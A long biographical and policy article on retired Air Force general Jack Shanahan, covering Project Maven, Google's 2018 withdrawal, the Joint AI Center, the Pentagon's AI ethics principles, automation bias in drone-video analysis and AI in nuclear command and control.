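# Jack Shanahan, Project Maven and the ethics of military AI

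## Project Maven and the dispute with Google, 2017 to 2018

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, led the Pentagon's first two large efforts to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into military use. From April 2017 to December 2018 he directed Project Maven, a programme that applied AI to drone video. He then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon created to spread AI across the department. He retired in 2020 and is now a fellow at the Washington think tank CNAS, whose introduction to a podcast interview, *Jack Shanahan* (2026), describes his name as synonymous with the department's adoption of AI. In 2018 Maven set off a revolt among Google's employees, who asked what counts as a weapon and how much say a company keeps over its product once an army has it. Both questions arose again in 2026, when the Pentagon broke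 with the AI company Anthropic.

Shanahan's background was in flying and intelligence, not computing. His official biography, the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, lists a chemistry degree from the University of Michigan, a commission in 1984 and more than 2,800 flying hours in F-4 and F-15E fighters and a reconnaissance aircraft. From 2003 he held several intelligence and command posts, and in 2013 he took over the Air Force agency for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (collecting information from aircraft and other sensors). In August 2015 he moved to the Pentagon as director for defense intelligence (warfighter support), under the department's intelligence chief, and he encountered the drone problem in that job.

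### More video than analysts could watch

By 2017 the US military was recording far more video than it could watch. Gregory Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. Nobody ever looked at most of the rest. The analysts spent much of their time counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Shanahan later said on a podcast by the think tank ITIF that ten hours of a twelve-hour flight might show nothing but clouds or empty ground, and that at first a person had to review all of it.

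According to Allen, the department had been recruiting analysts as fast as it could for years. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) quotes Shanahan as saying at GEOINT 2017, a conference on intelligence from maps and imagery, that adding 1,000 more was "neither realistic nor feasible in today's fiscal environment". This budget argument showed only that the department could not keep relying on hiring, and Shanahan's office looked to industry for evidence that software could do better. He told a university class that the military's own laboratories had good research but nothing ready to field, according to a paraphrase of the talk in Blank's *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War* (2020). Advisers pointed the office to YouTube, which was already handling video on a far larger scale.

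Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the new team a narrow first task, which was to "augment or automate" the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to organise the labelling of data, obtain algorithms, find computing power and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. It reported directly to Work every month. He wanted "actionable intelligence" at speed, and he wrote of "increasingly capable adversaries", a phrase that hardly fits ISIS. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Maven in 2026, says the larger motive was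 that Work's circle feared a war with China and wanted the speed that automation might bring.

### Shanahan above, Cukor below

Shanahan became Maven's director because Work's memo gave the role to whoever held his existing post. Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel and Maven's chief, ran the project day to day. Manson told Tech Policy Press that Cukor "led the real doing of it".

The idea seems to have been Cukor's too. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that Cukor thought of using AI on drone footage and that Work asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which was enough to win Work's approval.

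Shanahan's own account fits this fairly well. He told ITIF that he gave the problem to a Marine colonel, "a classic disruptor" who would never take no for an answer, and he described his own part to Blank's class as "top cover for the disrupter". That meant protecting Cukor from a bureaucracy used to buying equipment over many years, and making Maven's case in public. This supporting role also limits how much of Maven can be attributed to Shanahan, as does his departure in December 2018. Cukor stayed until late 2021, and much of what Maven became took shape after Shanahan left.

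### How the software learned

Maven began with computer vision, software that learns from labelled pictures to find and classify objects in new images or video. Manson found that the team explained the idea with a James Bond chase through a market, in which a label such as "motorbike" or "basket" popped up beside each object on screen. Maven was meant to label objects in aerial imagery in the same way.

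People first had to go through stored drone video, marking and naming each object of interest. Cukor said in July 2017 that the team was concentrating on 38 classes of object, chosen largely for the fight against ISIS, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Allen reported that they had labelled more than 150,000 images by December and hoped to reach a million by the end of January. They needed that many because a truck looks different from every height and angle, and when the picture is blurred. Collecting the footage was also laborious. Shanahan told ITIF that staff drove pickup trucks from site to site to gather video tapes.

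The labelled images were then used to train neural networks, which are programs containing many adjustable numbers. A network predicts what each picture contains, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next prediction closer. After enough rounds, the network can mark objects in unlabelled pictures. Training takes a lot of computation, and Allen noted that Maven had to build its own clusters of graphics processors because the department had nothing suitable.

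A detector of this kind can mark a vehicle but cannot determine whether the driver is a fighter or a farmer. In 2017, analysts still made that judgement.

The team gave the trained detector to a unit, whose analysts saw its markings on the screens they already used. The team then waited for failures. Shanahan told Blank's class that in Afghanistan the software could not identify women in full-length black burkas because its training pictures had contained none. The team added such footage to the training data, retrained the detector and sent it out again. The first updates took four or five months, and some later ones took about two weeks. Shanahan regarded this loop as the core of the project and said that an AI capability becomes useless if left alone for six months.

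He also held that the users, not the Pentagon, should decide when a version was good enough. That approach has much to recommend it as a way to build software, but it depends on mistakes doing little harm. Experts had advised the department to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be serious, and counting cars fits that description. But Allen, an admirer of Maven, pointed out in the same article that drone footage can also help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore lawfully be attacked. A detector trained without images of burkas is an "interesting little problem" (Shanahan's words, in Blank's paraphrase) when the task is counting cars, but a much graver one when the footage helps determine whether someone may be attacked.

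### First deployments

Maven started with six people and, Shanahan told ITIF, no money. It then secured tens of millions of dollars with support from both parties in Congress; Allen put the cost at about $70 million. Within four months, it had contracts with four Silicon Valley startups. In early December 2017, just over six months after the project began, its first algorithms reached intelligence analysts supporting real drone missions. That was unusually fast for a department that often takes years or decades to field anything.

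Accounts differ on how well the software worked. That same month, Allen reported strong praise from its users. In Manson's history, which Kraus summarises, the first algorithms went to Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. A contractor later helped the operators get some value from the system. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Yet more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson's account is safer to rely on because it draws on hundreds of interviews and years of hindsight, and Shanahan himself has called the first algorithm "relatively crude and brittle".

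Shanahan recalled in 2020 that Maven's goal had been a hundredfold improvement, but Cukor's stated goal in July 2017 was for one analyst to do two or perhaps three times as much work. During 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though many potential users remained reluctant.

### The contract and the letter

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017. Shanahan called this "a stunning development", since nobody had expected Maven to attract such a partner. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) showed how the two sides had kept the public from knowing. The contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and its terms barred press releases without mutual consent. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, wrote that the Pentagon would "not say anything about Google without our approval".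 Business Insider reported that Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". Black warned that the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be better for Google to release it on its own terms.

In October 2017 Shanahan visited one of Google's laboratories and met 50 of the people working on Maven. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, he told them that the department should never again field anything without built-in AI.

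Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, promised staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, and told them the deal was worth "only" $9 million. The leaked emails put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and mentioned spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, though Black's wording could also mean the budget of the whole programme.

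Employees answered with an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Gizmodo reported that about 3,100 of Google's more than 70,000 employees had signed by early April, and The Next Web puts the final count at roughly 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics backed the employees in a separate letter. Google held a debate three times in one day so that staff in different regions could watch. Greene maintained that Maven was not using AI for offensive purposes, and Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher and a leader of the protest, replied that nobody could easily limit what the military would do with it, according to a New York Times account quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon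 contract* (2018).

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Work would continue until it expired in March 2019, The Intercept (2018) reported. Six days later Google published AI principles stating that it would not design or deploy weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms". It would still work with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles promised less than the letter had demanded. C4ISRNET (2018), a trade publication on military technology, observed that only the clause on weapons was a firm refusal, and that how the others applied could depend on how a project was described.

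### Analysis or targeting

The protesters made a factual claim and a moral one. The factual claim was that a tool that finds people and vehicles in drone video will end up helping someone to strike them, whatever the supplier intends. The letter's signatories accepted Greene's assurances as far as they went, but replied that the technology, "once it's delivered", could "easily be used to assist in these tasks". The moral claim was that Google's engineers should not help to make war at all, and could not pass responsibility for their work to the customer. The signatories thought it made no difference that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. The philosopher Peter Asaro asked whether Google in particular, with its intimate access to the lives of billions of people around the world, should lend its best technology to the military dominance of one country.

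The Pentagon responded mainly to the factual claim, saying that Maven processed information and people decided what to do with it. Cukor had said in 2017 that AI "will not be selecting a target" any time soon. Captain Sean Heritage, then acting head of the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, told C4ISRNET that Maven was meant to reduce collateral damage and that "there's goodness in that". He acknowledged that there is always a risk in how others will later use a technology. He also repeated Work's jibe that Google seemed to have less difficulty contributing to AI in China.

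Shanahan said that Maven "is not a weapons project". That was accurate about the software of 2018, which drew boxes on video and controlled nothing. But it did not fully answer the letter, which had said that Maven would help people use weapons, not that it was one. Work's memo supports the letter's claim, since intelligence is "actionable" when somebody can act on it, and Maven first served a bombing campaign. Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019), which quoted Shanahan, noted in passing that the analysis could detect targets for other forces to strike. C4ISRNET pointed out that the same software might help a patrol avoid an ambush or help plan a raid on a camp when few guards are present, and that nothing in the code separates the two uses.

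The claim that Google "should not be in the business of war" is a moral one, and facts about drone video cannot settle it. Shanahan plainly accepted that Maven would contribute to targeting and still thought it right to build.

### What Shanahan made of it

Shanahan gave his fullest account of the dispute in November 2019, at a conference where he appeared with Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. He spoke warmly of Google, saying it had worked to the end of its contract and delivered products the Pentagon was "very pleased with". He blamed poor communication for the dispute. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said, and he thought that transparency, and a willingness to explain what each side wanted, "may be the biggest lessons of all". He called the affair a "canary in a coal mine" and said that it would have happened to somebody sooner or later, and that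 it was better for it to happen then than on the verge of a war.

This was a guarded admission. In the same appearance, he said that the government had been willing to talk and that Google had been reluctant. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) quotes him as saying that "the company made a strategic decision" not to discuss the work. The leaked emails partly support him, since Google could veto publicity. But the Pentagon had agreed to those terms, which required "mutual consent" and so allowed it to veto publicity too.

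Secrecy also explains less of the dispute than Shanahan wanted it to. It surely fed what he called the "wild stories" about Maven, and it gave employees a grievance. But the employees who wrote the letter had heard Greene's explanation and found it inadequate. Shanahan had trouble believing this, although their objections were central to the dispute. "It was not controversial to me," he said in FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'*, adding that it was controversial to nobody except "some people who just don't like what we're doing".

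By 2021 Shanahan's tone had softened a little, but his position had hardly changed. He told ITIF that Maven had "made a lot of mistakes", as any startup would, and that he would be proud of it for the rest of his life. He praised the Google engineers on the project as world class and stressed that they had not been the ones protesting. In 2019 he had said that some of them felt almost ostracised by their colleagues.

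### Who turned out to be right

The protesters were right on the factual question. Manson reports that Cukor wanted a digital map of the battlefield with white dots that a user could click to get a coordinate and target it, and that he expected Google to build it, "a kind of Google Earth for war". The idea was controversial inside the Maven team. When Google declined to renew its contract, Cukor took the idea to the data company Palantir, and the result was the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting across the US military. So the programme was already moving past the line Greene drew between analysis and offensive use while she was defending it to her staff.

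The military kept using Google's work after the company decided to leave Project Maven. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. The Intercept (2019) reported that the firm taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

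The Pentagon was right that people would still decide whether to strike. Pollard notes in *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, another review of Manson's book, that Maven Smart System still keeps a person in the loop, though officers disagree about whether it is a weapons system. Shanahan was also right that the breach with industry would not last. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Microsoft and Amazon filled the gap, and that Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and a year later accepted classified military use for "any lawful purpose".

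Transparency was the lesson Shanahan cared about most and the one least followed. Soon after the Google story broke, Maven became exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and the exemption lasted for years. Maven's budget is also classified.

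## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Pentagon's ethical principles, 2018 to 2020

On 27 June 2018, less than four weeks after Google told its staff that it would leave Project Maven, the Pentagon created the JAIC. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense and no relation to Jack, signed the memo establishing it. According to GovAI's *JAIC*, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, had called in October 2016, before the dispute, for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to push applied AI.

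Maven had since given the department a practical reason to want a joint AI center. Its team had to collect its own video, build its own computing clusters and work out its own contracts, and every later AI team would have to do the same. Jack Shanahan told a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2019 that the department had run about 511 projects with AI as their main focus in fiscal year 2018, and he could not say whether they served a common end. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502* records his proposed solution, a shared stock of data, software tools and standards that any team could use.

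### What the JAIC could order

Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the new centre would oversee almost all AI work by the armed services and defence agencies. In practice its power was much weaker. The JAIC reported to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. It was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, while the services kept authority over smaller ones. Shanahan conceded in a written statement that the JAIC would not control how the services ran even the larger projects or spent their money. It could press the services to use common tools, test to common standards and share what they learned.

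In March 2019, Senator Martin Heinrich asked Shanahan whether the services were coordinating their larger projects with the JAIC. Shanahan replied that "it's not fully in place yet". He also lacked complete figures for the services' spending and was relying on other Pentagon offices to collect them.

Shanahan could not command the military services, so he planned to attract them with money, data and tools. He set aside about $30 million for six to ten projects that the services would lead. He told the senators that he had the authority he needed, but reserved the right to come back in a year and "make a different case". By May 2020 he was saying that within two years the JAIC would need its own authority to buy technology.

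In March 2019 the JAIC had 30 people, all on loan from elsewhere in the department, and Shanahan expected more than 50 within five months. Permanent posts would come only in fiscal year 2020. For that year the department requested $268 million for the JAIC, slightly more than the $250 million for Maven and well below the $409 million for AI at DARPA, the department's long-term research agency. Later in 2019, in an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Shanahan still listed hiring and stable funding among his biggest problems.

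### Helicopters, wildfires and then targeting

The JAIC began with predictive maintenance for the H-60 helicopter. Predictive maintenance software learns from old maintenance records what tends to precede a breakdown, so mechanics can replace a part before it fails. Developers can check its predictions against the failures that occurred.

The best figures in the Senate record come from another office, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, which had tried a commercial product on Air Force planes. Early results suggested a potential 28 percent cut in unscheduled maintenance across six subsystems of the E-3 radar plane, and more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5 transport. These were projections from a trial, and Shanahan hoped to extend the method to other aircraft. He gave no result for the H-60 in his testimony or the West Point interview,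 so neither is evidence that the helicopters flew more. He did describe problems with the data. Maintenance records were often missing, wrong or too coarse, and the services recorded related systems in inconsistent ways. He thought, plausibly, that these lessons would matter to every later project.

The JAIC also reused Maven's tools to help crews responding to wildfires and hurricanes search an area and decide where to send aid. Shanahan called this "an inspiring, societally-beneficial, life-saving mission". The work was close to the search and rescue that Google's new AI principles expressly allowed. The published numbers again come from DIU, which held a contest in 2018 to identify objects in overhead images. The best entries were 300 percent more accurate than the government's baseline. After Hurricane Florence, the winning algorithm helped emergency staff find flooded areas and impassable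 roads. Shanahan gave no figure for time or lives saved by the JAIC's own disaster project.

The JAIC's plans included combat from early on. In March 2019 Shanahan told the senators that his staff were outlining a project for 2020 aimed at "peer competitors", meaning countries such as China and Russia. By the time of the West Point interview the project was called Joint Warfighting and covered targeting, autonomous ground reconnaissance and "sensor-to-shooter" systems, which shorten the time between detecting something and firing at it. All of it was at an early stage. In May 2020 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton won an $800 million contract to support the JAIC's warfighting AI.

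Shanahan defended this order of work as a safety measure. He told the Combating Terrorism Center that the department was trying AI in "lower-consequence operations" first and learning to manage it without risking lives. That sequence is sensible, but his list of lower-consequence operations included intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance alongside maintenance and disaster relief. Maven worked in surveillance, where a wrong label can lead to a death.

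### Who wrote the principles

The Defense Innovation Board, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, drafted the ethical principles. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, writes that the defense secretary asked for them in 2018 and that the board issued them on 31 October 2019, after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings. The board must therefore have started in the summer of 2018, just after Google's announcement.

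The Defense Innovation Board heard from more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments, and tested its draft principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. Its *AI Principles* lists arms control activists, human rights lawyers, AI researchers and retired four-star generals among those who took part. Shanahan's JAIC advised the board, which quoted his warning that future commanders might have only "seconds and microseconds" to decide.

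The proposal was not binding until Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted an edited version on 24 February 2020. Shanahan played a larger part at this stage, explaining the principles to the press, while the JAIC took on coordinating their implementation. He had already hired an AI ethicist. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that he attributed most of the edits to lawyers and said that they kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's text. A comparison of the two versions suggests that some of the edits mattered.

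### The five principles applied to drone video

Suppose a system flags vehicles in drone video as possible military trucks and passes them to an analyst. The principles, as worded in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, would apply to it as follows.

"Responsible" means that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. If the system flags a bus and an officer orders a strike on it, the officer cannot blame the software, and neither can the people who built and fielded it. The board's version also made people responsible for "outcomes", a word the adopted text omits.

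The "equitable" principle commits the department to deliberate steps to "minimize unintended bias". A detector trained mostly on footage from one country might mistake another country's farm pickups for armed trucks, so the team should measure its errors separately for different regions and kinds of vehicle. Maven's failure to recognise women in burkas was this kind of error. The board had proposed stricter wording, asking the department to "avoid" such bias where it would harm people.

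The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to understand the technology well enough for their role, and its data, methods and design to be open to audit. The analyst should know that a box on the screen marks a resemblance to the training pictures and doesn't show who is driving. After a mistaken strike, an investigator should be able to find out which version was running and what footage it was trained on. Shanahan pointed out that the department had widened this principle, since the board's draft required only "technical experts" to understand the technology.

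A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. If testers have tried the detector only on desert footage in daylight, it needs new tests before a unit uses it over a snowbound city at night. Each retrained version also needs new tests, which is a serious demand on a programme like Maven that depended on frequent updates.

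"Governable" means that the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. If a new camera causes the detector to flag every bus, somebody must be able to notice and turn the detector off. The board had specified "human or automated" deactivation, a compromise reached after debate over whether to require that a human be able to do it. The adopted text does not say who or what deactivates the system. This omission hardly matters for software that draws boxes, because the analyst can ignore them, but it matters much more for a weapon.

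None of the five principles rules out any particular use of AI, though Shanahan himself would exclude nuclear command.

### Ethics as a military advantage

Shanahan did not think the principles would hold the military back. He wrote to the U.S. Senate that there was "no inherent contradiction" between using AI ethically and safely and deterring war. He argued that testing served both aims, because evidence that a system works as intended gives commanders reason to rely on it and reduces the risk to civilians. He told the Combating Terrorism Center that if the department could not carry out a mission with AI ethically, "then we will not use AI for that mission".

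He admitted that authoritarian governments had some advantages, because they faced fewer barriers to fielding technology and often skipped rigorous testing. But he called these advantages temporary and expected careful militaries to do better in the long run. He predicted in the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* that whichever country put AI ethics principles into practice well "will lead in AI for many years".

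The principles also had a diplomatic use. Shanahan said at their adoption that European allies shared much of the American approach, in "stark contrast to Russia and China", whose military use of AI raised concerns about human rights and international norms. A public set of rules could also help to win over some American AI companies and their employees. Senator Gary Peters had earlier asked Shanahan about Google's departure, and he answered that many AI companies did not depend on defence money and that their employees might have ethical concerns.

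His argument is convincing when it concerns errors. A detector that confuses buses with military trucks is bad for civilians and useless to a commander, and testing helps with both problems. The argument is weaker when a restraint takes time. If the detector is right 95 times in 100 and an analyst needs two minutes to check each flag, a commander under fire may prefer to skip the check. Shanahan's own remark about microseconds shows how strong that pressure could become. In such a case ethics and speed conflict, at least during the battle. He predicted that the careful side would win in the end, but offered little evidence for this.

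The contrast with Russia and China had similar limits. The remarks that Navy Times quotes include no examples of either country's conduct, and a promise to behave better than a rival doesn't set a definite standard.

### What "appropriate" means, and who checks

Critics objected to the wording. "The word 'appropriate' is open to a lot of interpretations," the anthropologist Lucy Suchman said in an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). She worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". In the drone example, "appropriate" judgment could mean that an analyst studies the video for ten minutes, or that an officer glances at a list of flags and approves them all.

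No single level of judgment suits every system. A tool that predicts gearbox failures needs less supervision than one that helps to choose targets, and one rule for both would be too strict or too lax. Shanahan also stressed that the law of war, the rules of engagement and commanders' judgment would still apply to anything the department fielded. For these reasons, a one-page list cannot settle how much judgment each system needs, but they don't rule out a minimum for the most dangerous uses. The board had suggested that the JAIC start by sorting the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, with more scrutiny for the riskier ones. Without a system like this, each command can decide for itself what "appropriate" means.

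Enforcement was the other weakness. The principles were the department's own policy, and they gave no outside body the power to punish a breach. The JAIC had the job of coordinating them, but its main task was to speed up the adoption of AI, and it did not control the services' projects. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI, Shanahan replied that the responsibility would be "widely shared". He meant that engineers, trainers, commanders and users all had duties, which is true, but sharing responsibility this way left no single official accountable for a failure.

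Defenders could point to real checks on the department, but most of these enforce the law or a contract, and the principles were supposed to add something to both. The Defense Innovation Board noted that the department already trains its forces in the law of war, investigates reported violations and takes corrective action. Congress controls the money and can summon officials, as it had summoned Shanahan. Shanahan also promised guidance for procurement, and a buyer can insist on a test written into a contract.

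### After Shanahan

Shanahan left the JAIC on 1 June 2020 and retired from the Air Force. Michael Groen, a Marine lieutenant general, took over that October after an interim director. The next administration continued to speak of restraint. Its defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said in July 2021 that the military's use of AI "must reinforce our democratic values", according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US to Responsible AI* (2021). In 2022 the department merged the JAIC with its digital service and its analytics office to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the JAIC ceased to exist as a separate body on 1 June that year. The new office was still operating in 2026.

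It is less clear whether the principles still apply in 2026. There is no public sign that the department has repealed them. A banner on its 2020 announcement now marks it as part of a historical collection, but other old releases carry the same banner. Formally, the principles could coexist with the Pentagon's 2026 demand for "all lawful" uses of commercial AI, since that demand concerns what suppliers may forbid. But a supplier that accepts the demand has to trust the department to apply its own principles.

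## Human-machine teaming, nuclear weapons and talks with China, 2020 to 2025

In retirement, Shanahan worked on two problems that Maven and the JAIC had left open. One was how people should share tasks with software that is often wrong. The other was what happens when a rival state fields the same kind of software and neither side can predict how the other's will behave.

### Dividing the work

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task so that people and software each do the part they do better. Shanahan described his version in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December. He would give software the jobs where volume and speed matter, such as sorting large stores of data, finding anomalies, combining reports from many sensors and planning supplies. People would set the aims and make the judgments.

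In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he listed abilities he believes machines cannot replicate, including causal reasoning, common sense, moral judgment and deductive reasoning. Deductive reasoning was a poor choice, since AI models now do a great deal of it well. In the same essay, he predicted that AI would match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks. If he is right, the case for human control has to rest on moral judgment and responsibility, because people's advantage in skill will keep shrinking.

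Shanahan did not rule out autonomous weapons. He told the senators that AI should help people make better decisions and that, where feasible, systems might also "take actions based on human-defined conditions". He added that this "potentially includes the employment of weapons". A person would then set the rules in advance but might not approve each shot. Four years earlier, Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) had described a stricter Pentagon position, under which a person would always make the final decision to use lethal force.

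Shanahan thought much of the benefit of AI would depend on the interface between person and machine. Clumsy screens and controls have long annoyed troops, and he expected them to become "a debilitating condition" in AI systems. He wanted everyone in the forces, from recruits to generals, to receive AI training throughout their careers. He also wanted testing throughout a system's life, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But he warned the senators that risk aversion leads to irrelevance, and he recommended fielding early versions and improving them with their users, as Maven had done.

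### Ninety true alerts and 999 false ones

A hypothetical example shows why the human matters in human-machine teaming. Suppose a drone records 100,000 video frames, of which 100 show the target. A detector catches 90 percent of these, giving 90 true alerts, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 frames, giving 999 false ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are correct, or about one in twelve. Even a decent detector produces mostly false alerts when targets are this rare, because its small error rate applies to so many empty frames.

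A test in which half of the frames showed the target would hide this. The same detector would give 45,000 true alerts and 500 false ones, so about 99 percent of its alerts would be right. Testers therefore need footage in which targets are about as rare as in real operations.

Even with all those false alarms, the detector saves a lot of labour. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each frame would need about 278 hours to review the whole recording and about three hours to review the alerts. Suppose the analyst recognises 95 percent of the real targets among the alerts and accepts only 2 percent of the false alarms. Now suppose a commander wants the answer in one hour, so the analyst has a little over three seconds for each frame and starts accepting 20 percent of the false alarms.

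| | Real targets accepted | False alarms accepted | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Careful check | about 86 | about 20 | 81% |
| Hurried check | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

The detector's list is mostly wrong before anyone checks it. A careful check makes it mostly right, but after a hurried check seven in ten entries are wrong, even though a person has approved every one. Neither check finds the ten targets that the detector missed, because nobody looks at those frames.

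Trusting machines too much can do the same damage as haste. In his essay, Shanahan warns of this tendency, known as automation bias, especially in a crisis when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. An analyst looking at a box already labelled "truck" is more likely to see a truck. People can also trust machines too little. Somebody who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss a twelfth alert that is real. Shanahan says in a footnote that he is "equally wary" of people who disregard the machine and follow their gut.

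Training may help with both. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias could become less likely as people gain experience with AI. But people learn from experience only when they find out that they were wrong, and an analyst may never hear who was in the truck. The check is also much more useful when the analyst has something the detector lacks, such as a second sensor or knowledge of the area, than when the analyst only looks again at the same blurred frame.

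Some critics doubt that the person stays in charge at all. Paul Scharre of CNAS popularized the image of the "centaur", a team in which a human head directs a machine body. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US military podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke instead predict "minotaurs", teams of people directed by an AI. The invented example already partly fits that description, because the detector has chosen the 1 percent of the video that anybody will see. Shanahan wants people to define the conditions under which software acts, but that doesn't let the analyst see the other 99 percent.

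### The nuclear exception

In September 2019, while he still ran the JAIC, Shanahan told a conference at Georgetown University that nobody was a stronger supporter of AI in the department, "but there is one area where I pause", referring to nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense put "No AI" in its headline, which is firmer than "pause". He was blunter about an article arguing that America needed a "dead hand", a system like the Soviet one designed to order a launch automatically if the country's leaders were dead. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said.

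His two reasons were that a nuclear launch was "the ultimate human decision" and that the technology was immature. Only the second reason weakens as the technology improves. By 2025 he was relying mainly on the first, writing that the decision "must remain a distinctly human responsibility".

By then he also thought that automated launch was the easier part of the problem. His 2025 essay distinguishes nuclear command and control from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The first is the president's authority over the weapons, and the second is the equipment, networks, procedures and people that carry out that authority. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he was almost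 certain that AI would enter the systems around them.

He named Maven's computer vision as one possible source of trouble. In a hypothetical case, a detector like the one above wrongly marks several farm vehicles as mobile missile launchers, and an analyst in a hurry accepts the alerts. A large language model then drops the word "possible" when summarising the analyst's report, and a planning tool counts the launchers and raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. A president with minutes to decide would see three warnings that seem to confirm one another but all come from one mistake. Shanahan calls such chains "cascading effects", and he particularly worries that leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading.

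Accurate detectors create a different danger. Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Mobile launchers and submarines provide much of that confidence because they are hard to find. If AI let one side track them reliably, the other might feel pressure in a crisis to fire before it lost them. Better testing would not remove this danger, because the software would be working as intended.

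Shanahan considered LLMs a more immediate risk than they appeared, and he judged those of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. (In 2026 he judged fully autonomous weapons similarly.) He pointed out that LLMs have very little real evidence about nuclear decisions to learn from, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war and have seriously considered using them in few crises. He worried still more about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal across several systems without step-by-step instructions. He thought it would be much harder to enforce limits on an agent than to give it a task.

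He expected AI to be valuable, at little risk, in warhead design and weapon safety, and did not propose banning it from all nuclear work. For other nuclear uses, he asked governments to identify where AI affects the information that leaders receive, to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option, and to prohibit particular uses if the studies showed that the combined risk was too high.

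A speaker in the *PONI Live Debate* at CSIS, a Washington think tank, was more permissive, arguing that AI suits almost all of NC3 except automated authority to release weapons. She admitted that she was probably exaggerating for the sake of the debate. She and Shanahan both oppose automating the launch decision, but she treats other uses of AI as acceptable unless somebody shows a problem, while he would apply the precautionary principle and study each connection first. His approach is slower, and there may be too many connections to study them all. But a false warning of nuclear attack could do so much harm that the delay seems worth accepting, at least for systems that feed directly into warning.

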